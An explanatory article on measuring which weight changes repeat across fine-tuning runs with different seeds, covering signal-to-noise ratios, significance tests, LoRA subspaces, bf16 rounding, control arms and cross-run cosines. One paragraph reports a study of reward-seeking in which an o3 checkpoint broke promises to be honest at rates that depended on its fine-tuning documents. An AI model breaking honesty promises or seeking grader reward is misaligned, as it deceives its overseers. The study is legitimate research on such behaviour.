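# Telling consistent weight changes from noise across fine-tuning runs: signal-to-noise estimates, significance tests and the number of runs needed

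## Weight updates, seeds and the two parts of a change

A neural network, such as a language model, turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers called weights (or parameters). Training sets these weights. At each step, a program takes a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the network's output is on them (the loss), and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining does this over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a much smaller data set, usually to give the model a skill or style of answering that it lacked.

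By the end of fine-tuning, many weights differ slightly from their starting values. The weight update is the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, writes it as $\Delta W$, with one matrix of differences for each matrix of weights. For questions about single weights, it is easier to number them from 1 to $m$, where $m$ is often in the billions, and write $d_{ij}$ for the change in weight $j$ in run $i$. Each run is one complete fine-tuning from the same starting weights with the same recipe.

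Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of models, look at the update to find out what a fine-tune did. They often claim that the fine-tune changed certain weights, but such a claim applies only to a single run unless someone knows that a rerun would change the same weights.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning, a kind of fine-tuning that rewards good outputs, changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. They then compared two runs, differing only in the seed, on an 8-billion-weight model. About 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, which is well above the 36.7% expected by chance but still leaves out roughly four in ten. The count is lenient because it includes weights that went up in one run and down in the other. It also depends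 on a tolerance for rounding in bf16, a 16-bit number format in which small changes can disappear.

### What a seed controls

Two runs of the same recipe differ because training involves random choices. The training program takes these choices from a pseudo-random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) explains that the choices typically include the initial weights, the examples in each batch, and the network units that dropout randomly switches off during training.

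The initial values matter less in fine-tuning than that list suggests, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. The seed sets initial values only where the recipe adds new weights, such as a new output layer or the matrices used in LoRA. LoRA is a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ and adds their product $BA$ to a frozen weight matrix.

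Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a widely used fine-tuning library, uses seed 42 by default, and a separate setting can fix the data order. Rerunning the default script therefore repeats the same random choices and shows almost nothing about how much results vary by chance. Changing the seed does not always change every random choice. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports the spread over three seeds, but the seed changed the initial values and dropout and not the data order, so the reported spread is a lower bound. PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2018) warns that even identical seeds may give different results on other hardware or in other releases.

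### Why small differences grow

Suppose two runs start from identical weights and draw different batches at step one. Their gradients (the directions in which to move the weights) differ, so their weights differ slightly after that step. At step two, and at every later step, they would get different gradients even from the same batch.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, describe training as a repeatedly applied map from the current weights and some noise to the next weights. To see how much of the divergence between runs comes from the map itself, they gave two copies of a network exactly the same noise and altered one copy slightly near the start. Altering a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way into training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network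 Optimization* (2021) reports that an even smaller change, altering one weight by the last bit of its 32-bit representation, produced about as much variability in performance as any other source of randomness.

Both results come from networks trained from scratch. Pretrained networks are much more stable, by orders of magnitude according to Kwok and colleagues. But their fine-tunes of the language models BERT and OLMo still diverged when the perturbation was early or large enough, and more pretraining sometimes made this worse. So it seems reasonable to expect two fine-tuning runs to agree partly, and to measure how much they agree for the training recipe in use.

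### How much results vary with the seed

The effect is easiest to see in test scores. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks, varying only the random seeds. One seed set the data order, and the other set the initial values of the final layer, which holds 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. On scores with a maximum of 1, the standard deviation over runs was 0.061 for judging paraphrases, 0.069 for textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and 0.101 for grammaticality, but only 0.0028 for sentiment, the task with by far the most training data. Part of the spread on the three smaller tasks came from failed runs, which scored about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

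Dodge and colleagues ran every combination of the two kinds of seed to separate their effects. Fixing either seed barely reduced the variation. On the paraphrase task, the standard deviation fell from 0.061 to 0.058 with the initial values fixed and to 0.059 with the data order fixed. The initial values were random for only 0.0006% of the weights, but they mattered about as much as the order of the whole data set.

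*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) found similar results five years later, after fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of the score (labelled a variance in the paper, although the formula takes the square root) ranged from 0.07 percentage points on a task of spotting duplicate questions to 18.22 on one version of the entailment task. A standard deviation that large on a two-way question suggests that some of those runs also failed outright. On that task, two runs gave the same answer to only about 72% of the questions on average.

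Results also vary with the seed in larger models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek, and spent weeks interpreting differences in accuracy between recipes before they retrained one recipe with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain. Yet the seed did not affect how much the model reasoned in Greek, which was the same in all three runs. Safety results can also be consistent in one respect and vary in another. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), every fine-tune raised the model's harmfulness score above that of the base model, but in the most extreme case the score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

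Reruns are still uncommon. Of 85 papers that Bethard reviewed, 24 used a single fixed seed, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes the scarcity of multi-seed comparisons to the cost of fine-tuning large models. Error bars computed within a single run are no substitute for reruns. Altaf computes intervals by resampling a model's layers, and notes that they describe the spread across layers, not how much a second run would differ. Altaf trained second runs to measure that difference.

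### The shared part and the run-specific part

Suppose someone could repeat a recipe forever, with a new seed each time. The changes of weight $j$ would scatter around an average, $\mu_j$, the shared part of its change. Any single run misses this average by some amount $\varepsilon_{ij}$, the run-specific part:

$$d_{ij} = \mu_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Splitting a change into these two parts requires no assumptions, since any number equals an average plus a deviation from it. The assumptions are that the runs are independent and follow the same recipe. The shared part, $\mu_j$, depends on the recipe as well as the weight, so it would change with a different learning rate or different data.

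The standard deviation $\sigma_j$ gives the typical size of $\varepsilon_{ij}$, that is, how far the change of weight $j$ usually strays from its average. Dividing one by the other gives the per-parameter signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR:

$$\delta_j = \frac{|\mu_j|}{\sigma_j}$$

If the deviations follow a normal distribution, a weight with an SNR of 1 moves in its shared direction in 84% of runs. A weight with an SNR of 0 is equally likely to move in either direction.

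Nobody can run a recipe forever, so in practice one has $n$ runs and estimates both quantities from them:

$$\bar d_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{ij}, \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_{ij}-\bar d_j\right)^2}$$

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects for the sample mean $\bar d_j$ always being a little closer to the data than the true mean $\mu_j$.

### Two weights, five runs

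Take two weights and five runs, with changes in units of 0.0001.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | SD | SNR | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.255 | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| Weight B | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.55 | 0.39 | 0.88 |

For weight A, the deviations from the mean are 0, −0.3, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.26, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.065. The standard deviation is therefore 0.255, and the mean is 8.2 times as large. Weight B has about half the mean of A and ten times the standard deviation.

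Weight B moved further than weight A in runs 1, 3 and 4, so a researcher who had only one of the five runs and ranked weights by the size of their change would have put B first in three cases out of five. The size of a change in one run combines the shared part with the run-specific part, and the researcher can't separate them using that run alone.

With five runs there is something to test. The null hypothesis for a weight is that it has no shared part, $\mu_j = 0$, so that any average change is an accident of these particular seeds. To judge it, one compares the mean with its own uncertainty. A mean over $n$ runs typically misses the true value by about $s_j/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.114 for A and 1.14 for B, and the ratio of the mean to this quantity is the t statistic:

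$$t_j = \frac{\bar d_j}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

Apart from its sign, $t_j$ is the estimated SNR times $\sqrt{n}$. More runs therefore make the same ratio more convincing.

The p-value is the probability of getting a t statistic at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis is true. With five runs and normally distributed deviations, it is about 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) for A and 0.43 for B.

Researchers usually choose a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and call a weight consistent if its p-value falls below it. A false positive is a weight that passes although its $\mu_j$ is zero. At a threshold of 0.05, this happens to 5% of such weights. That rate is tolerable when testing one weight, but testing a billion could produce up to 50 million false positives. The test can also miss a weight that does have a shared part. Power is the probability of detecting such a weight, and it depends on the true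 SNR and the number of runs. If weight B's true SNR were exactly the 0.39 estimated from its five runs, a five-run test at 0.05 would detect it only about one time in ten. Five runs are therefore too few to tell whether B has a shared part, and it would be a mistake to report that it has none.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced statistical training mistake a significant result for a large or meaningful one. But a significant change can be small. Weight A passes the significance test easily with an average change of 0.00021.

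A shared part of zero means only that a weight's change has no consistent direction over runs. The weight may still move a long way in every run, and that movement may affect what the model computes. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), 15 seeds of one LoRA recipe produced updates that were nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine of 0.026 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation), yet the fine-tuned models computed nearly the same function. The updates differed because LoRA's matrix $A$ starts at random and hardly moves during training, so the seed largely decides which weights change and in which direction. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) describes the same pattern in a language model, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.36 for two seeds that reached what was in practice the same solution. A weight-by-weight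 test would find little in such updates, even though each one was effective.

A consistent change also does not have to cause the behaviour of interest. When Altaf fine-tuned a model on human preferences, the weights moved in the same directions whether the labels were real or half of them were swapped at random.

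## Designing runs whose weights can be compared

Splitting a weight's change into a shared part and a run-specific part makes sense only if weight $j$ is the same weight in every run and the runs differ only by chance. Both conditions depend on choices made before training starts, and a wrong choice is hard to correct afterwards.

### Start every run from the same weights

Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change the function it computes. Training from random initial weights produces one of an enormous number of equivalent arrangements, so the unit at position 17 in one network has no particular relation to the unit at position 17 in another. Attention layers have even more freedom, because rotating the internal coordinates of an attention head can leave its output unchanged. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) derives conditions under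 which these symmetries make LoRA updates for the same task nearly orthogonal (at right angles) in different base models, whereas updates of a single base model correlate positively on average. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, note that adding and subtracting updates likewise works only when all of them come from the same starting weights.

Two models with the same architecture and name can still have unrelated weights. Altaf compared the released fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with the main release of its base model. The cosine between their weights was 0.00 across all 112 matrices, so they did not share an initialisation. The fine-tuned model's real parent was a checkpoint that the developers had published only as a side branch, and the cosine between those two was 0.995. The difference from the wrong base model still looked like an ordinary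 fine-tuning update. Altaf measured its stable rank, which is low when one direction accounts for much of a matrix's squared norm. As a fraction of the maximum, the stable rank was 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the real update and 0.336 for a random matrix of the same shape.

A cosine between the full sets of weights takes minutes to compute and catches this mistake, but it can't always pick out the exact parent. Two sibling checkpoints of the OLMo parent reached 0.991, which also looks like a match. A cosine of 0.995 means the two sets of weights differ by about 10% of their size, and 0.991 means about 13%. If the differences are unrelated, subtracting a sibling would give an "update" with roughly two-fifths of its squared size due to using the wrong parent.

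Subtracting the wrong parent is worse with several runs than with one, because it adds the same error to $d_{ij}$ in every run. This shifts the mean without changing the standard deviation, so the error looks like a very consistent change. Adding 20 to each of the five changes of weight B in the earlier table raises its SNR from 0.39 to 8.2, the same as weight A's. It is safest to save the starting weights to one file, load that file in every run (using checksums, not cosines, to check that the weights match), and subtract the same file at the end. If the recipe adds a new output layer, the file should also include that layer's initial values, unless the analysis leaves the layer out.

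### Decide what may vary

The shared part $\mu_j$ includes the effects of everything held fixed across the runs, while $\sigma_j$ reflects the variation caused by everything else. The choice of what to vary therefore determines which weight changes count as consistent. The factors that can vary are the data order, dropout, the data sample, the initial values of an adapter such as LoRA, and hardware nondeterminism.

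If a recipe uses dropout, each run should have a different dropout seed. Many recipes don't use it. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, for example, sets dropout to zero, so there is no dropout seed to vary.

Hardware adds noise to every run, even when all the settings are identical. Park and Cho trained ten adapters twice each, with the same initial values, the same data and the same batches in the same order. The accuracies still differed by 0.19 percentage points on average and by up to 1.10, which they attribute to nondeterministic 16-bit arithmetic on the graphics processor. One exact repeat of a single run shows how large this noise is, and it is worth the money mainly because it also reveals a seed that someone forgot to change. If a supposedly new run differs from an old one by no more than the exact repeat does, the seed probably had no effect.

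The order and sample of the data need more thought, because the most common design, reshuffling a fixed data set, can miss most of the noise.

### Why reshuffling understates the noise

Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and makes one full pass over the batches $b_1, \dots, b_T$. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $g_b(\theta)$ for the gradient on batch $b$, and $H_b$ for the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which that gradient changes as the weights move. Adding up the steps gives

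$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\eta \sum_{t} g_{b_t}(\theta_0) \;+\; \eta^2 \sum_{s<t} H_{b_t}\, g_{b_s}(\theta_0) \;+\; O(\eta^3)$$

The first term is a sum over all the batches, so it does not depend on their order. Reshuffling also changes which examples share a batch, but this does not affect the sum if every example has equal weight. Order matters only from the second term on, because each step slightly moves the point at which later gradients are computed. Swapping two batches $a$ and $b$ changes the result by $\eta^2 (H_b g_a - H_a g_b)$, which is tiny when $\eta$ is small.

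Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and is trained with a step size of 0.01 on two examples, whose gradients are $w - 1$ and $3w - 1$. The weight ends at 0.0197 in one order and 0.0199 in the other, a difference of 1%. If the second example is replaced with one whose gradient is $w + 0.5$, the weight ends at 0.0049, only a quarter as far from 0. With a step size ten times smaller, the difference due to order would shrink to 0.1% of the movement, but replacing the example would still reduce the movement to about a quarter.

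Most real recipes lower the learning rate during training, so earlier examples count for more and order matters even in the first-order term. If the rate falls linearly to zero over a single pass, reshuffling produces a quarter of the first-order variance that fresh data in a fresh order would produce. If it falls over three passes, each example appears early, in the middle and late, and the share drops to about 1/80. The standard deviation across reshuffled runs would therefore be half the true value with one pass and a ninth with three, so the estimated SNR would be two or nine times too high.

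These figures hold only while the weights stay close to where they started. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each step using recent gradients, which makes the order of the data matter more. Large steps also make the second term large. In the BERT experiments of Dodge and colleagues, data order affected test scores about as much as the initial values did. So the calculation shows the direction of the error from reshuffling, but the size of that error depends on the training recipe.

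The alternative is to give each run its own sample of data. Altaf gave the second run of each recipe a new seed and a new sample of training examples. The right design depends on the claim. To learn what one particular data set does to a model, a researcher should keep that data set and reshuffle it. A claim about a kind of training, such as "teaching the model to refuse changes these weights", needs new samples, because another team teaching refusals would not use the same examples.

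Samples should all have the same size and overlap as little as possible. If every run draws a fraction $f$ of a common pool, the variance over runs reflects only $1-f$ of the true sampling variance, so runs that each use half of the pool miss half of that variance. Without a larger pool, one can sample the data set with replacement, as in the bootstrap, though each sample then contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Smaller subsets overlap less, but runs on 40% of the data measure the effect of training on that amount, which may differ from the effect of training on all of it. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* adapts models to predict the brain activity of people watching television, and the correlation with the measured activity fell from 0.326 with all of the data to 0.324, 0.316 and 0.311 with 80%, 60% and 40% of it.

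### LoRA puts each run in its own random subspace

With LoRA, the random initial values of the adapter can drown out every other source of variation. The reason lies in how the adapter starts. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes the standard set-up: $A$ gets random values and $B$ starts at zero, so that the product $BA$ is zero and the model is unchanged at first. While $B$ is zero, the gradient of $A$ is also zero, and only $B$ moves. Let $G$ be the gradient for the full weight matrix. The first step changes $B$ by $-\eta\, G A^\top$, and the weight matrix therefore changes by

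$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G A^\top A$$

If the rows of $A$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, $A^\top A$ is a projection onto the space they span, as *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) points out. Each run therefore keeps only the part of the full gradient that lies in its own $r$-dimensional subspace, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. With Gaussian initial values, this subspace is uniformly random, according to *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026).

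Random subspaces of this kind barely overlap. If the matrix takes $k$ inputs, a random $r$-dimensional subspace contains on average $r/k$ of the squared length of any fixed direction. If two runs had the same full gradient, the cosine between their first steps would be about $r/k$, or 0.008 for a rank of 16 and 2,048 inputs.

Testing single weights works no better. The updates do share a component, since their average over many random draws of $A$ points along the full gradient. But even if only $A$ varies between runs, the SNR of a typical weight after that first step is only about $\sqrt{r/k}$, or 0.09 in this example, so it would take about 500 runs for its t statistic to reach 2.

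The average cosine of 0.026 over the 15 seeds of the brain-encoding recipe showed that trained adapters behave much as this calculation suggests. The updates were not small, since the largest singular value of each (its strength in its strongest direction) was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the frozen matrix. Yet the changes that any two adapters made to the model's predictions correlated at 0.934. This agreement built up gradually inside the model. On real inputs, agreement between seeds was only 0.151 for the change in a single adapted module's output. For the change in the model's internal features, it was 0.355 after one layer, 0.595 after sixteen, and 0.860 at the layer from which the predictions were read.

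Park and Cho found the same contrast in models that match images with text. They fine-tuned three such models on two classification tasks, with three seeds for each combination, which gives 18 pairs of seeds. The cosines between merged updates (the scaled product $BA$) were between 0.14 and 0.24. To compare the models' behavior, they measured how much fine-tuning changed the similarity between each image in a set and each class name. The cosines between these functional descriptors were between 0.93 and 0.97.

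The cosines in both studies are above $r/k$, probably because $A$ does move somewhat during training. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* supports this explanation. The cosine between the updates from two seeds rose from 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.0000005 to 0.36 at a rate a hundred times higher. The two updates differed almost entirely on the input side, where their strongest directions agreed at only 0.07, compared with 0.99 on the output side.

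### What to do about LoRA

Researchers should compare the product $BA$, not the factors, because different factors can give the same product: $BA = (BC)(C^{-1}A)$ for any invertible matrix $C$. For example, flipping the signs of both $A$ and $B$ leaves the model unchanged, but averaging the factors over two runs that differ only in this way gives zero. The product takes more storage than the factors. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 16, the factors hold about 131,000 numbers and the product holds 16.8 million. The product's entries are far from independent, which matters for the statistical tests.

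Runs that draw $A$ at random start in different subspaces, and comparing $BA$ doesn't correct for this. One remedy is to draw $A$ once, save it with the starting weights, and load it in every run before setting that run's own seed. The runs then work in the same subspace, at least at first, so their weights can be compared. If the recipe also freezes $A$, it is enough to compare $B$, which has far fewer entries to test than $BA$.

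When runs share $A$, the results depend on it. A weight that passes the test has been shown to be consistent only for this $A$, and another draw might give a different list. Sharing the initial values can also make different kinds of training look alike. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, two different losses trained with the same seed gave updates with a cosine of 0.996, far more similar than two runs of the same loss with different seeds. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* attributes part of the resemblance between losses to the shared initial values. Anyone who shares $A$ should therefore repeat at least a few runs with a second draw and check how many of the listed weights are still consistent.

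*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* instead recommends comparing activations (the numbers a model computes internally for a given input) rather than weights. This works with any $A$, but it needs a set of test inputs, the answer may depend on which inputs those are, and it no longer identifies any weights. It seems to be the right choice when the question is what the model learned. For questions about single weights, full fine-tuning is cleaner if memory allows it, because it has no random $A$.

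### Keep enough digits

Even well-designed runs can lose most of their updates to rounding. The bf16 format keeps 8 significant bits, so a change to a weight $w$ disappears if it is smaller than roughly $|w|/256$ (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*). For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000003, which is about 26 times too small to change that weight.

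Whether small steps add up depends on the precision in which the training program stores the weights. If it keeps a master copy in 32-bit precision (fp32) and uses bf16 only for the calculations, the steps accumulate, and after about 26 in the same direction the bf16 value changes too. If it stores the weights themselves in bf16, each step is rounded away, and the weight may never change. Miahi and Belilovsky found that in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, about 99% of the weights had the same bf16 value after a step as before it, although about 99% had received a nonzero gradient.

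Altaf's first round of runs kept the weights in bf16, and 77% to 98% of them never changed. The learning rate was 0.00002, at which a typical step can move only weights smaller than about 0.005. This kind of failure is dangerous here because it repeats from run to run. Which weights can move depends largely on their starting sizes, and those are the same in every run, so the set of changed weights will overlap even if the gradients have nothing in common. (Rounding may explain some of the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found between reinforcement learning runs.)

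Keeping the weights in fp32 fixes this, though they then take twice as much memory as in bf16. Altaf still trained models of about half a billion weights on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory by storing the optimiser's state in 8 bits. Counting the weights whose change is exactly zero after training, leaving out any layers the recipe froze, shows whether rounding is still a problem. In Altaf's corrected runs, at most about 1 weight in 100,000 had not changed. A share of several percent means that rounding has erased part of the update.

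The final weights also need to be saved in fp32. Suppose weight A from the earlier table starts near 0.02, where neighbouring bf16 values are 0.000122 apart. Its five changes lay between 0.00018 and 0.00024. Saving in bf16 would turn four of them into 0.000244 and one into 0.000122, and the SNR would drop from 8.2 to 4.0. If all five had been rounded to the same value, the standard deviation would have been zero and the SNR infinite. Released checkpoints are usually in bf16, so they already have this problem. Altaf found that 14% of the entries in the Qwen2.5-1.5B update were exactly zero, as were 39% and 52% of the entries in the updates from two later training stages of OLMo 2.

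### Add a control arm

Even when runs pass every check so far, a test against zero can detect many consistent weight changes that have nothing to do with the specific content of the data. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step, in every run. General features of the text, such as its format or most common words, can also push the same weights in the same direction each time.

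A control arm is a second set of runs that follows the same recipe on data without the content of interest. With a control arm, we test whether $\mu_j$ differs between the arms instead of whether it is zero.

It is hard to design a control that removes the content of the training data and keeps everything else the same. Altaf used Wikipedia articles and Python code as controls for instruction data and matched the number of training tokens (the word pieces that the model reads). But the code files were long, so the same number of tokens took only about 680 steps instead of 1,840, and the update was about 40% smaller. Matching the steps instead required more than 2.5 times as many tokens, so no control of this kind matches both.

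Breaking the link between inputs and targets makes a control run match the real run more closely. Altaf's control for preference training swapped half of the labels at random but kept the same prompts and responses. Both arms therefore trained for the same amount on the same text, though they still shared the unswapped half of the labels. The brain-encoding researchers shifted the recordings by between 7 and 55 hours relative to the films, so every target was a real brain response to something else.

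A third option is to train the two arms on opposite content. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on matched sets of documents, one describing an automated grader that rewards completing the task and the other a grader that rewards honesty. They then measured how often each copy broke a promise to be honest. For an early checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, the rates were 40% and 24%, both well below the rate before fine-tuning. A comparison with the original model alone would therefore suggest that either set of documents made the model more honest. The researchers suspect that both sets lowered the rate simply by mentioning honesty a lot. Only the comparison between the arms shows the effect of what the documents claimed about the grader.

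A control arm doubles the number of runs, and the difference between two averages is noisier than either average. With $n$ runs in each arm and equal spread, its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Pairing the runs can reduce this noise. If run $i$ of both arms uses the same $A$ and the same examples in the same order, part of the run-specific deviation is common to the pair and cancels when the control's change is subtracted from the main run's. This difference, computed for each weight and pair, can replace $d_{ij}$ in the formulas for the SNR and the t statistic. Pairing works well when the control uses swapped labels, because the inputs are identical, but less well when it uses Wikipedia, because the inputs differ and the paired runs share less.

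### Checklist

Before training:

1. Save the starting weights, including any newly added layers, to one file. Load it in every run and compare checksums.
2. For a released pair of models, compute the cosine between the full sets of weights. A value near 0 means they are unrelated. Values above 0.99 are normal for ordinary fine-tunes but do not prove that the base is the exact parent.
3. Write down whether the claim is about one data set or about a kind of training. For a kind of training, draw a new sample of equal size for each run, with little overlap.
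4. Reseed the data order and dropout in every run, and hold the learning rate, its schedule, the number of steps and the software fixed.
5. With LoRA, either share one saved $A$ and plan a few runs with a second, or plan to compare activations.
6. Keep the weights in fp32 during training and in the saved files.
7. Choose a control that matches the recipe as closely as possible, give it as many runs as the main arm, and pair the seeds.

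After training:

1. Count the exactly unchanged weights in every run and every trained matrix. With fp32 weights, expect around 1 in 100,000 or fewer.
2. Repeat one run exactly, and confirm that runs with different seeds differ by more than the repeat does.
3. For LoRA, multiply out $BA$ with its scaling factor before computing any statistic.

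## Measuring how much of the whole update repeats across runs

It makes sense to look at the whole update before single weights. Two or three runs can be enough to estimate quite precisely how much of the update repeats, but they are far too few to identify which weights change consistently.

Write $d_i$ for the whole update of run $i$, a list of $m$ numbers, and $\|d_i\|$ for its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. The cross-run cosine compares two such lists:

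$$\cos(d_1, d_2) = \frac{\sum_j d_{1j}\, d_{2j}}{\|d_1\|\,\|d_2\|}$$

It is 1 if both runs move the weights in the same proportions and 0 if the two updates are unrelated.

### Why two runs are enough

The numerator adds up one product per weight. Splitting each change into its shared and run-specific parts gives

$$d_{1j}\,d_{2j} = \mu_j^2 + \mu_j\varepsilon_{1j} + \mu_j\varepsilon_{2j} + \varepsilon_{1j}\varepsilon_{2j}$$

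The last three terms average to zero over many pairs of seeds because the runs are independent. The product is therefore an unbiased estimate of $\mu_j^2$, but it is very noisy for any one weight. For weight B in the earlier table, it is −3 for runs 1 and 2 and 12 for runs 1 and 3. Summing the products over a billion weights cancels most of these errors, so the total is close to $\|\mu\|^2 = \sum_j \mu_j^2$.

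The squared length of a single run also contains the squares of the run-specific parts, which are never negative and so can't cancel. Its average is $\|\mu\|^2 + \sum_j \sigma_j^2$. Dividing one by the other gives the expected cosine:

$$c \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

So $c$ is the share of a typical update's squared length that comes from the shared part.

If the run-specific parts of different weights were independent and equally large, a cosine from a single pair of runs would miss $c$ by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.00003 for a billion weights. In practice these parts are correlated. A batch that pushes one hidden unit harder than usual moves many of the weights feeding that unit together, and their errors don't cancel. The effective number of weights allows for this:

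$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the run-specific part along its $k$-th independent direction (an eigenvalue of its covariance matrix). If the noise is equally strong in all $m$ directions, $m_{\text{eff}}$ equals $m$, and if it all lies in one direction, $m_{\text{eff}}$ is 1. The error of the cosine is roughly $1/\sqrt{m_{\text{eff}}}$, so even 10,000 effective weights would be enough to estimate $c$ with an error of about 0.01.

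A third run is still useful because it gives three pairwise cosines instead of one, and if they differ a lot, one of the runs has probably failed. The program should add up the products in 64-bit precision, because a 32-bit running total over a billion tiny numbers loses precision.

### From the cosine to the signal-to-noise ratio

The cosine converts directly into a squared SNR for the whole update:

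$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} = \frac{c}{1-c}$$

This is an average of the squared SNRs of the single weights, in which noisier weights count for more.

Averaging $n$ runs leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the noise by $n$. The reliability of the average is the share of its squared length that comes from the shared part:

$$R_n = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sigma_j^2} = \frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}$$

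This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to calculate how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions. $R_n$ is also the expected cosine between the averages of two separate sets of $n$ runs.

Suppose two runs have a cosine of 0.2. The squared SNR is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which corresponds to an SNR of 0.5. If every weight had exactly that SNR and the deviations were normal, only 57% of the weights would move in the same direction in both runs, against 50% by chance. The reliability grows slowly:

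| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability at $c = 0.2$ | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Two runs are therefore enough to measure $c$ to two or three decimal places, but their average is still two-thirds noise.

A cosine of 0.2 is not unusually low. Park and Cho's LoRA updates had cosines between 0.14 and 0.24. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* found a cosine of 0.026, and at that value even the average of all 15 seeds would have a reliability of only 0.29.

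Dot products between updates from different runs don't overstate the shared part on average, because the runs' noise is independent. Averaging the runs first and comparing the squared length of the average with that of a typical run does overstate it, because the average still contains noise. With three runs, this ratio would be 0.47 for $c = 0.2$ and 0.33 if nothing were shared.

However, errors that repeat in every run count as shared. If someone subtracts the wrong parent model and that mistake accounts for two-fifths of each update's squared length, a true cosine of 0.2 would be measured as 0.52. A surprisingly high cosine is therefore a reason to check the starting weights again.

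The cosine also doesn't show how consistency is distributed across the weights. A value of 0.2 could mean that every weight has an SNR of 0.5, or that a fifth of the weights repeat perfectly while the rest move just as far but are pure noise. These cases support very different conclusions about single weights, and telling them apart requires estimates for each weight. It also helps to compute the cosine separately for every matrix, because otherwise the matrices with the largest changes dominate it.

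### Comparing with a control arm

If there is a control arm, the cosine between a main run and a control run, $c_{AB}$, shows how much of the shared part would appear without the content of interest. Noise in both runs lowers this cosine, and dividing by the cosines within each arm corrects for that:

$$\cos(\mu_A, \mu_B) \approx \frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

With cosines of 0.2 within each arm and 0.15 between them, the two shared parts have a cosine of 0.75. A researcher who saw only the 0.15 might think the arms had little in common. The runs in this comparison should have different seeds, because runs with paired seeds share some noise, which would raise $c_{AB}$.

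### Fifty fine-tunes of one image model

The most thorough measurement of this kind comes from work on averaging models. Researchers had found that averaging the weights of dozens of fine-tuned models gave a better model than any one of them, and Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, wanted the same benefit from only two. To see what averaging does, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 50 times on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the seed, which controlled the order of the images and their random cropping and distortion.

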